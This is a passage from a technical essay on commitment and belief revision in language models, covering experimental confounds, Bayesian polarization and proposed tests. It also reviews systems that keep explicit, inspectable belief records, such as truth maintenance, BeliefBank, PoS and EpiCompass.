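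They then ran the standard test with a new control group. Eighty people ranked 15 art prints, and each chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth. Half chose before ranking the prints again, and the control group chose afterwards. Among those who chose first, the chosen print gained 2.20 places on the rejected one between the two rankings. In the control group, the print they would later choose gained 1.75 places, which was not significantly different. In a second study, 100 people knew that they would receive the print they chose, and the gains were 1.94 places for those who chose first and 0.94 for the control group (p = 0.06). Choosing may therefore have some effect, but much of the apparent effect also occurred in people who had not yet chosen.

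Chen and Risen also offered a general proof. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that the theorem is wrong as stated, although it holds in a particular case. They add that the pattern also appears in experiments where people choose blindly, so their preferences cannot have guided the choice. The dispute is about how general the flaw is. The art-print experiments show that the flaw can matter in practice, whether or not the theorem holds.

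The same flaw can affect tests of language models. Suppose an experimenter selects questions on which a model's measured confidence in "A" is 0.5, but the model actually answers "A" 70% of the time on half of them and 30% of the time on the rest. Of the cases where it answered "A", 70% come from the first half. If the experimenter deletes the answer and asks again, the model will repeat it in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. Anyone who expected 50% would mistake the difference for a mild attachment to the initial answer, although the model could not see that answer.

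If a coin flip decides which answer goes into the model's reply, the cases with "A" contain equal numbers of both kinds of question, and the expected rate is 50%. Any excess over 50% must come from the assigned answer. Comparing shown and hidden answers on the same questions also avoids the problem, because the selection is the same in both conditions. Kumaran and colleagues made this comparison, so the criticism does not apply to their main result.

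The measure of confirmation bias in *DERELAB* is more easily confounded by reasoning errors. In cases where a model has just accepted a conclusion, it compares the model's accuracy after supporting facts with its accuracy after weakening facts. A model that misinterprets one of the rules may accept the conclusion both before and after a weakening fact. It will then score well on the supporting facts and badly on the weakening ones, even if its earlier answer had no influence on the later one.

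A randomly assigned reply may look unlike anything the model would have written. An alternative is to use the randomness in the model's own output. If a model that answers directly gives "A" and "B" a probability of 0.5 each, sampling already picks between them at random, and the answer is still the model's own.

An experiment could also give every model the same answer and vary only how freely the model seemed to choose it. *Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) did something similar with GPT-4o. In some conditions, the researchers told the model that it could freely choose whether to write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, but that they needed one kind more. In others, they demanded that kind. The paper reports a humanlike tendency towards consistency that depended on whether the model had been offered a choice. In the bag task, the prompt could tell a model either that it had picked "A" or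 that its instructions had required "A", with the rest of the conversation unchanged.

### Updating that only looks biased

Even with random assignment, an experimenter could mistake sound reasoning for bias. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that two people can see the same evidence and update their beliefs in opposite directions while both following Bayes' rule.

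In one of their examples, a patient has one of four diseases. Y1 and Y2 belong to one class, and L1 and L2 to another. A test indicates the right disease 70% of the time and each of the wrong ones 10% of the time. One doctor starts with probabilities of 0.40 for Y1, 0.25 for Y2, 0.05 for L1 and 0.30 for L2, so her probability for the Y class is 0.65. One test then indicates L1 and another indicates Y1.

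The tests cannot both be right. This doctor initially considered Y1 eight times as probable as L1, so for her the L1 result is probably wrong. When she multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the two results, she gets 0.028 for Y1, 0.0025 for Y2, 0.003 for L2 and 0.0035 for L1. The Y class now has a probability of 0.82. For a colleague whose starting probabilities for the two classes are swapped, the probability of the L class rises from 0.65 to 0.82. To an observer, each doctor seems to have dismissed the test that contradicted a first guess and used the other to confirm it.

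Jern and colleagues tried a version of this problem on 417 people. Some participants had starting probabilities that made greater certainty the correct response, and also had to say which test was more likely to be accurate. Of these, 43% became more certain, compared with 22% in a control condition where the results did not distinguish between individual diseases. Many participants still responded incorrectly, but the differences between conditions went in the direction Bayes' rule predicts.

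A model that discounts a photograph because it conflicts with a well-supported answer may therefore be reasoning correctly. The same analysis shows that people who agree on the relevant probabilities can rationally change their beliefs in opposite directions only if something besides the hypothesis, such as which of the four diseases is present, affects what the evidence means. The bag task avoids this ambiguity because the chance of a red ball depends only on the type of bag. Six blue balls and three red should lower a model's confidence in A, whatever it believed before, but only if it trusts the description. A model that suspects the draws were invented has another factor to consider.

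Some patterns remain irrational on any reading. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who becomes more confident that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin gives red, black or green. A model would show the same pattern if its confidence in "A" rose after both supporting and contrary draws. This is one reason to include both kinds of draw.

The experiment can also detect a subtler form of the same mistake. *Rational Polarization* points out that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's present opinion must equal the average of the opinions they expect to hold later. For example, a model might have confidence 0.8 in A before seeing one more ball. The ball will be red with probability 0.6, which would raise its confidence to 0.89, and blue with probability 0.4, which would lower it to 0.67. The average is still 0.8. If the model's confidence instead averages 0.85 over many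 fairly drawn balls, its confidence is rising for no good reason, even if every update goes in the right direction. *Rational Polarization* argues for giving up the standard assumptions, so a critic could still dispute calling this irrational.

### A version with pictures

For a vision-language model, the nine balls can be nine coloured dots in a picture. The odds stay the same, but the model's report of the evidence now also tests its perception. If it miscounts one dot and reports five blue and four red instead of six and three, the correct shift for that count is 0.7 instead of 2.1. The dots have to be big enough to stay visible if the model shrinks the image, as some models do. The new picture should come in a new user message, because models respond poorly to pictures that change in the middle of a reply.

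Dots are unlike ordinary images, so a second set of problems would use photographs of birds that go from blurred to sharp, as Bruner and Potter's pictures did. The true likelihood ratio of a photograph is unknown, so the experimenter would show the sharp picture to a fresh copy of the model, with no initial answer, and measure how far its log-odds move. If they move by 1.9, but by only 0.6 in a copy with "parrot" in its reply, the earlier conversation has reduced the effect of the picture. A copy that saw the blurred picture but gave no answer would show how much of the reduction is due to the blurred picture.

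To measure the direction of misreadings, the experimenter could ask each copy to describe the beak without naming the bird, then have a judge guess the species from the description alone. If the judge guesses "parrot" more often for copies assigned "parrot" than for copies assigned "eagle", the assigned answer has changed how the model describes the picture.

This measure would miss changes of emphasis. Im and colleagues studied a story about an airline passenger who complained about a delay in front of the flight attendants. The user had suggested that the passenger was in the wrong. When the researchers simulated removing that suggestion, Gemma became more likely to write that the passenger was responding to the attendants' poor "behavior" instead of poor "service". Neither word is a clear misreading, but together such choices can change the verdict.

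### What behaviour alone cannot settle

More than one cause can contribute. An average shift of 0.6 could mean that a model moves by 0.6 every time, or by 2.0 in 30% of runs and not at all in the rest. Results from individual runs would distinguish these cases, but they would help less if one run combined a slight misreading with a slight pull towards the visible answer. The model also reports the evidence in a separate copy of the conversation, where it may count the balls correctly even if it miscounted them when answering.

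A habit of trusting earlier replies, learned in training, is hard to tell apart from commitment. An assigned answer has no reasoning behind it, but the prompt doesn't disclose this. The experimenter could add that a coin flip chose the answer, which would be a reason to ignore it. But this would also show that the model didn't choose the answer, which should weaken any commitment to it. If the effect then disappears, the result is consistent with both explanations.

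Models may also recognize a bag of coloured balls as an exam question, and a capable model that reasons in writing may simply compute the odds. It would then show no effect of commitment, even though it might still defend a wrong answer in an ordinary conversation. Putting the same odds into a less familiar setting, such as inspection reports from two factories, would make recognition less likely. If the results changed, the experimenter would know that the setting mattered. Matching results would be reassuring, but a model that recognized the problem in its new setting would also produce them.

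Asking the model why it kept its answer will not resolve these cases. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) had models predict their own behaviour in various tests, including one in which a user disputes a model's answer to an exam question. When the models could see the test items, other models' pooled predictions of a model's behaviour were at least as accurate as its own. The models seemed to be describing AI systems in general. Explaining past behaviour is a different task from predicting future behaviour, but this result gives little reason to expect a model to have special insight into why it kept an answer.

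Intervening inside the model can narrow the possibilities. Armstrong found that removing a single direction from a model's activations left at most 17% of the first answer's influence on the second, while removing a random direction left most of it. An experimenter could remove the same direction from model X while it reads the contrary draws. If its shift rose from 0.6 to 1.9, that would mean the trace of its earlier answer had been limiting the shift. Removing the direction can have side effects, and in two Qwen3 models it also changed answers to questions asked on their own. Even a successful result wouldn't show whether the trace represents a commitment or learned trust in earlier replies.

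## What would a system with an explicit record of its beliefs need?

In the bag experiment, researchers have to infer a model's beliefs from its answers, reports and activations. A system could instead keep its beliefs in a record outside the model, where people can read and edit them. If the system kept a wrong answer despite contrary evidence, an engineer could look up whether it had received the evidence, how much weight it had given that evidence and which reasons still supported the answer. This works only if the record contains enough information to guide revision and the system's answers depend on the record.

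### A list of beliefs is not enough

The simplest record is a list of what the system believes. In *Belief Revision: A Critique*, first presented in 1996, Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern argue that such a list cannot determine how an agent should revise its beliefs. Suppose two systems both believe that the pirate's bird is an eagle and that the picture's caption is accurate. Both then discover that the caption names a parrot, so one of the two beliefs must be false. Each system should give up the belief it is less sure of, which may be the eagle for one and the caption's accuracy for the other. Identical lists can't capture that difference, so the record also needs to include how sure the system is of each belief.

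The strengths of a system's beliefs can change while its list of beliefs stays the same. Suppose a system trusts the caption slightly more than its own identification, and an expert then confirms that the bird is an eagle. The system already believed this, so its list doesn't change. But when it reads the caption, it may now keep "eagle" instead of dropping it. An agent's epistemic state is everything that determines how it will revise its beliefs, and many epistemic states can have the same list. *Iterated Belief Change, Computationally* (2022) assumes that there are infinitely many for every set of beliefs.

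The record also needs to include old evidence and rejected explanations. Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* describes an agent that tests a circuit and prefers the explanation with the fewest faulty parts. The results so far fit a fault in part 1, a fault in part 3, or faults in both part 2 and part 7, so the agent believes that either part 1 or part 3 is faulty. If the next test rules out both of these single-fault explanations, the agent has to abandon that belief and search for two-fault explanations that fit every test so far. It can do this only if it has kept the old results and can bring back an explanation it had set aside. The models in BeliefTrack often failed to bring back such explanations.

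The system should also record evidence separately from its interpretation. Friedman and Halpern suggest treating what an unreliable sensor reported as certain, and representing the actual state of the world separately, since the sensor may have misreported it. For a vision-language model, the picture, the description "hooked beak" and the conclusion "eagle" would be three entries. If the system kept only the description, it could not check the picture again for a misreading.

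Dates matter because new information can mean either that the system was wrong or that the world has changed. Suppose a system has recorded that a table is in one office and then learns that it is in another. If someone moved the table, the old entry was true when the system made it, but if the entry was a mistake, the system has to recheck everything it inferred from that entry. *PACMI* (2026), a memory system for language-model agents, keeps old entries after newer ones replace them, because the old entries still correctly answer questions about the past.

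The experiments on language models suggest two more requirements. Some models recognized that a fact weakened a conclusion and kept the conclusion anyway, so the model that writes the text should not be free to ignore the update. Others bet against the probabilities they had just stated, so a record can be correct and have no effect. The full list is then:

- rival hypotheses, including some that currently look unlikely
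- a strength for each hypothesis
- the evidence, with its source and date, stored apart from its interpretation
- links from each belief to the reasons for it
- a rule for changing strengths that the text-generating model cannot override
- answers that depend on the record

### Keeping track of reasons

Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, published in 1979, links each belief to one or more justifications, each of which names the other beliefs it relies on. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications still holds, and "out" otherwise. For example, the system might believe that a bird is an eagle for two separate reasons, the caption and the hooked beak, and infer from that belief that the bird eats meat.

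| Step | Caption | Hooked beak | "It is an eagle" | "It eats meat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reasons available | in | in | in | in |
| User withdraws the caption | out | in | in | in |
| User also withdraws the beak | out | out | out | out |
| User restores the caption | in | out | in | in |

After the first withdrawal, the second justification still holds, so the program keeps the conclusion. The ten models that Park and colleagues tested on the priority task got this kind of case right less than half the time when answering directly. After the second withdrawal, the program marks both the conclusion and what followed from it as "out". This means only that the system has no reason to believe them, so the right answer at this point is "unknown".

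Doyle's system also does not allow circular support. Suppose that after concluding "eagle", a model adds that the bird must have strong talons, and the record then lists the talons as a reason for "eagle". Each belief now supports the other. If the caption and the beak are withdrawn, the program traces the support back, finds no reason outside the two beliefs, and removes both. The students in the firefighter study, by contrast, kept a belief because of an explanation they had built on evidence that was later withdrawn.

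Finding the beliefs that depend on a withdrawn statement takes little computation. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) does this for conversations with language models in less than a microsecond, and it finds every affected statement if the researchers supply the true links. Obtaining those links is harder. *PACMI* takes them from annotations in the test data. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), a model extracts them from dialogue while seeing only part of the stored memory. If the model misses a link, the system may keep a belief whose only reason has been withdrawn. The system will also drop a belief it should have kept when one reason is withdrawn and the model has overlooked a second.

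Doyle's program works with one set of assumptions at a time. Johan de Kleer's 1986 version labels each belief with every set of assumptions that would support it. It might label "eagle" with "the sharp photograph is genuine" and "parrot" with "the blurred photograph was read correctly". Both beliefs stay in the record, and the system can work out what follows from each without choosing between them. But neither program records degrees of belief, so neither can represent evidence that makes "parrot" less likely without ruling it out.

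### An early record for a language model

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, added belief strengths to the record and connected it to a language model. They asked a question-answering model thousands of yes-or-no questions about animals and plants, and stored each answer with the model's confidence. They also supplied 2,612 rules, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail", each with a penalty for breaking it. A program called a constraint solver then changed answers to make the total penalty as low as possible.

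Suppose the model assigns confidence 0.9 to the claim that a swallow is a bird and 0.6 to the claim that it is a fish, and the penalty for being both is 1. Keeping both answers carries a penalty of 1, dropping "bird" a penalty of 0.9 and dropping "fish" a penalty of 0.6, so the solver drops "fish". The system also adds the model's stored beliefs to the prompt for new questions. The model at first answered that swallows have gills, but answered correctly when the prompt included the statement that a swallow is not a fish. Together, the two methods made the system's answers more accurate and more consistent.

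BeliefBank has no evidence to withdraw, since the strength of each belief is just the model's confidence in its own answer. The solver can also add errors. If the model wrongly and confidently answers that swallows have gills, scales and fins, the solver may drop the one correct belief, that a swallow is a bird, because doing so restores consistency at the lowest penalty.

### Computing beliefs outside the model

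*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) goes further by having a separate program, rather than the language model, set the strengths. The program applies Bayes' rule after each observation. The model then uses the resulting probabilities to choose what to do, without seeing the history behind them.

They tested the engine with GPT-4o on a standard problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. Listening uses up one point and indicates the safe door 85% of the time. After one report, opening the door that seems safe is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. After two matching reports, the probability that the door is safe rises to 0.97 and the average rises to 6.7 points, so it is better to listen again than to open a door after one report.

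GPT-4o chose the safe door in 38 of 40 games with the engine, compared with 32 of 40 when it saw only the latest report and 32 of 40 when it kept a summary of its beliefs in its own words. In those last two conditions, it always opened a door on its first turn. In a second set of games, the same engine won only 21 of 25 (84%). A variant that left out one step of the calculation won 23 of 25, although that step makes no difference in this game until a door has been opened. Differences of a few games can therefore arise by chance, and the engine's advantage may be smaller than the first set suggests.

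The second task was to attack a network of six computers, each of which might be vulnerable or secure. The model with the written summary had the highest average score, but the differences were within the margin of error. These results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract of better returns on both tasks. Because of the cost, Chattopadhayay and Halder ran only three of their ten planned variations and compared the engine with two of six alternatives.

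The engine satisfies the last two requirements on the list by design, but it lacks links to reasons. It carries forward only the current probabilities, so taking back one observation would mean replaying the log without it.

The system also needs a complete list of hypotheses in advance and the probability of each observation under each hypothesis. Suppose the list contains only "parrot" and "eagle", but the bird is a hawk. If three independent features of the photograph are each five times as likely for an eagle as for a parrot, starting odds of 4 to 1 for "parrot" become 125 to 4 for "eagle", and the system gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.97. Bayes' rule cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that is missing from the list. The engine raises an alarm when an observation is impossible under every hypothesis, but not when it is only very unlikely under all of them. Adding "some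 other bird" would help, but someone would have to decide how probable each feature is for an unspecified bird. The list can also become too long. Six computers with two possible conditions each give 64 combinations, and 20 computers give more than a million.

### Letting the model write the record

A language model can propose its own hypotheses and describe situations that nobody listed in advance. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability in a system called PoS. The model writes a structured description of the current situation and marks each entry with its source, a confidence level and any supporting evidence. It also lists what it still has to find out and do. After each action, the model drafts an update, a checker looks for contradictions and unsupported claims, and the model revises the draft. It then chooses its next action based on this record instead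 of the full history.

The table gives success rates for Qwen3.7-Plus, one of the three models tested, on household tasks, office-style tasks with long inputs, software faults and medical cases.

| Method | ALFWorld (household) | LOCA-Bench (long inputs) | RCA-100 (software faults) | ClinDiag (medical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 62.7% | 43.6% | 24.3% | 38.9% |
| Best of four other methods | 72.4% | 52.6% | 28.2% | 41.9% |
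| PoS | 88.8% | 56.4% | 38.8% | 45.0% |
| PoS without the consistency check | 73.9% | 44.6% | 31.1% | 44.5% |
| PoS without detecting trapping | 73.1% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 42.4% |

On LOCA-Bench, the record without its consistency check did barely better than the full history, so writing beliefs down was not enough there. On the medical cases, the check made almost no difference. PoS also used about five times as many tokens as the full-history method on the software faults, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation.

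The last row refers to what Luo and colleagues call belief trapping, in which an agent keeps acting without getting closer to its goal. PoS looks at the last few steps and computes

health = 1 − P × max(S, R)

P is the share of open questions or tasks that stayed open throughout, S is the share of steps without progress, and R measures how often the same situation recurs. PoS computes a health score separately for questions and tasks and uses the lower one. If three of four questions stayed open, four of five steps brought no progress, and R is 0.4, health is 1 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.4. When health falls below a threshold, PoS steers the agent away from what it has been doing. If the obstacle is missing information, PoS requires evidence that can distinguish between the remaining possibilities. The exploring models in the study by Hong and colleagues seldom found such evidence.

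An agent can be trapped without being committed to an answer. It can also be committed without looking trapped, because in the diagnostic tasks PoS counts a step as progress if the agent's confidence changes by more than a small amount in either direction. An agent that became steadily surer of a wrong diagnosis would therefore seem to be making progress, although the measure of recurrence might still reveal the problem.

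### A fixed rule for accepting corrections

In *Truth for Believable AI*, Cochinescu (2026) built a layer that uses rules to decide whether to accept a user's correction. It stores each belief with a confidence score and a source: the model's own knowledge, a document, an inference or a user. The layer accepts a correction if the old belief's confidence is below 0.75 or if a stored document supports the correction. Otherwise it keeps the belief and logs the refusal. It can admit a mistake only if the log contains a matching change, so it can't apologize without having changed a belief, as some models do.

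With Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the layer accepted 44% of true corrections to its stored beliefs and 15% of false ones, so it was somewhat selective but rejected more than half of the true corrections. It also missed several targets Cochinescu set in advance, including one for how well its expressed confidence matched its accuracy.

One reason was that the strengths were unreliable, which makes even a rule that the model cannot override of little use. When the layer took them from the model's output probabilities, the expressed confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. Taking them from how often repeated answers agreed raised this to 66%.

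The rule can also cause the problem it is meant to prevent. The layer stores an accepted correction with a fixed confidence of 0.85, which is above the threshold for resisting further corrections. If a user wrongly corrects a weak belief and then tries to undo the mistake, the layer will reject the second correction unless a document supports it. The layer would then be keeping a wrong answer because it had already accepted it, with no language model involved in the decision.

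### Registries for AI scientists

A scientist's record needs room for hypotheses that nobody has thought of yet. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a registry for hypotheses about materials, such as which crystal structure a simulation method predicts for a family of compounds and why. The model assigns each hypothesis a probability when it proposes it, and can change that probability only by attaching evidence that passes a validation step. The model can mark a hypothesis as "supported" at 0.8 or above and "refuted" at 0.2 or below, or shelve it as "dormant" by giving a reason.

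The log makes individual revisions easy to follow. Confidence in one textbook mechanism fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Confidence in a refined version fell from 0.58 to 0.18, after which the model turned to other explanations. A comparison agent without the registry spent 83% of its research steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. However, this count includes only explicit updates. The registry provides tools for making them, while the comparison agent had no particular need to write them down.

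Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, studied agents that design experiments to find a hidden scientific law. In about a quarter of the failures they classified, the agent recognized that evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but did not revise it. Their system, EpiCompass, stores every experiment with its result and requires each hypothesis to be executable. In a task to find an altered law of gravity, for example, a hypothesis is a formula that predicts the force between two masses. The system runs every hypothesis on all the stored experiments and labels each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral. It also records unexplained results and untried directions, and uses them when it prompts the model for new hypotheses.

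EpiCompass did better than the three alternatives with all three language models tested, with relative gains in accuracy of up to 21% over the strongest alternative. It also reduced failures to revise. But a formula that a model invents after seeing the data tends to fit those data, so agreement with old experiments is weak support for it. Takahara and Mizoguchi therefore had the agent use its final rules to predict the structures of compounds it had not yet examined.

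The systems divide the work between the model and the surrounding program differently:

| System | Source of hypotheses | Who or what sets the strengths | Evidence kept | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank | Researchers | The model's confidence; a solver can reverse answers | None | Stored answers |
| Belief-State Engine | Researchers | Bayes' rule | In a log | Only the probabilities |
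| PoS | The model | The model, after a check | Sources, and evidence where available | The record |
| Cochinescu's layer | The model, documents and users | Fixed formulas | Type of source | A stored belief, if there is one |
| Registry for materials research | The model | The model, when evidence passes a check | Attached to each hypothesis | The registry and the rest of the agent's work |
| EpiCompass | The model | The model, after programs test each hypothesis | All experiments and results | A summary of the record and the history |

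### Can a model rationalize in its own record?

In the systems that can handle new hypotheses, the model also sets the strengths. It could misread evidence as favouring its answer, record the misreading and then cite the record as support. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes a general form of this problem. An agent tentatively classifies a task as risky and calls a "risk expert" tool, which is another language model. The tool returns "high risk", and the system files this as an observation alongside database records and sensor readings. The agent's classification now seems to have independent support, though the tool added no new observation.

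They argue that such circular justification is unavoidable in systems that treat all tool outputs alike. They propose labeling every source as an observer, a computation or a generator of claims, and never counting a generator's output as an observation. This rule is too strict for a vision-language model, whose reading of a photograph is both an observation and generated text. It also leaves out the real evidence that a second model can provide. A model that is right 85% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the first model's, is as informative as listening for the tiger. The danger is in counting a reading as independent when the same model produced it with the same earlier answer in view.

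PoS is open to this objection because the same language model writes the update and checks it. The check may detect that the record describes a microwave as both open and closed, but if the model misread a picture when writing the update, it may well repeat the mistake when checking. EpiCompass is partly protected because it runs a formula on stored data, so the calculation itself isn't biased toward a particular result. However, the model still sets how much each conflict should lower its confidence.

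The materials registry shows why a system needs more than a tidy record of its beliefs. Every hypothesis in the three tasks ended as supported, refuted or dormant, and "supported" was the most common outcome in each task. Every hypothesis with a starting probability above 0.7 ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi say this could mean either that the model gave high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them or that it did not test those hypotheses hard enough.

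A calibration check could help decide between them. If 20 independent hypotheses each had a probability of 0.8, about four should turn out false, and the chance that all 20 were true would be about 1%. The model built many of its hypotheses from earlier ones, so they were not independent, and a fair check would need many separate research questions. The starting values also made support easy to reach, since hypotheses the model formed by merging others began at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold. A merged hypothesis that asserts everything its parents did cannot be more probable than the least probable parent.

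### Better updating without a record

Training can improve how models update their beliefs, even without an explicit record of those beliefs. The models trained on BeliefTrack learned to restore candidates they had ruled out, and models trained on withdrawal tasks learned to keep answers that still had support. *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026) extends withdrawal training to agents with explicitly labelled dependencies.

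Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, trained models on conversations in which the user adds information or corrects earlier details. They chose conversations where the model failed but could solve the problem when it received all the correct information in one message. The training rewards correct answers and adds a second reward:

reward = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

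Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the original model would have given each token of the new answer if it had seen only that single message. An answer that still relies on a price that was later corrected would be improbable in that setting, so it gets little reward. Chen and colleagues report that this worked better than standard fine-tuning, and that training on mathematics also helped with programming.

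They attribute the original failures to "contextual inertia", a tendency to stick to earlier reasoning. GPT-4o traced 70% to 90% of the errors to the model's previous replies. But the single message leaves out both the user's original mistakes and the model's replies, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. As with BeliefTrack, successful training does not show why the models failed before, and it gives engineers nothing to inspect when the models fail again.

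A chain of thought can serve as a temporary record if the model writes down its progress. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, trained versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B to solve equations. Those that wrote out the current equation more often were more accurate and needed fewer training examples. They were also more fragile, because they relied on what they had written, including any mistakes. The researchers tested this by replacing 20% of the steps with random ones that the model could undo, such as adding 5 to both sides. The version that wrote every intermediate equation then gave 333 correct answers, while the version that wrote none gave 473.

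### Altering the record

An experimenter can test whether a system uses its record by changing the record and leaving the conversation alone. Lanham and colleagues used the same logic when they inserted errors into a chain of thought. In the bag task, the correct response to such a change can be calculated exactly. After all 13 draws, the record holds six red balls and seven blue, so the probability of type A is 0.33. If the experimenter changes one stored blue ball to red, the probability should rise to 0.67 and the answer should change from B to A.

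| Change | Probability of A in the record | Answer if the system uses the record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | B |
| One stored blue ball becomes red | 0.67 | A |
| The probability becomes 0.67, with the draws unchanged | 0.67 | A |
| One blue ball becomes red in the conversation only | 0.33 | B |
| An unrelated entry changes | 0.33 | B |

The second and third rows test different connections. If the probability stays at 0.33 after the stored ball changes, the strengths do not depend on the evidence. If the probability changes but the answer does not, the model is basing its answer on something else, probably the conversation. In the third row, the experimenter has to ask for the answer before the system recalculates, because a sound update rule would restore the probability to 0.33. Bets and answers to follow-up questions should change along with the answer, as after any genuine revision.

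Chattopadhayay and Halder came close to this test when they stopped observations from changing the probabilities. The record stayed at 50% for each door, and in 23 of 25 games GPT-4o was still listening when time ran out. Its actions therefore followed the record, but it had no history to follow instead. They planned but did not run a version that would show the model its last five actions and observations. Freezing the probabilities in that version would show whether the model still followed the record when the history pointed to a door.

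A system could pass all of these tests and still rationalize when it fills in the record. To check, the experimenter would randomly choose which hypothesis leads in the record, as the bag experiment does with answers, and then ask the model to enter the colours of the dots in a new picture. If its mistakes favour the leading hypothesis, that hypothesis is distorting the evidence before it reaches the update rule. To avoid this, a fresh copy of the model could make the entries from the picture alone, without access to the record.
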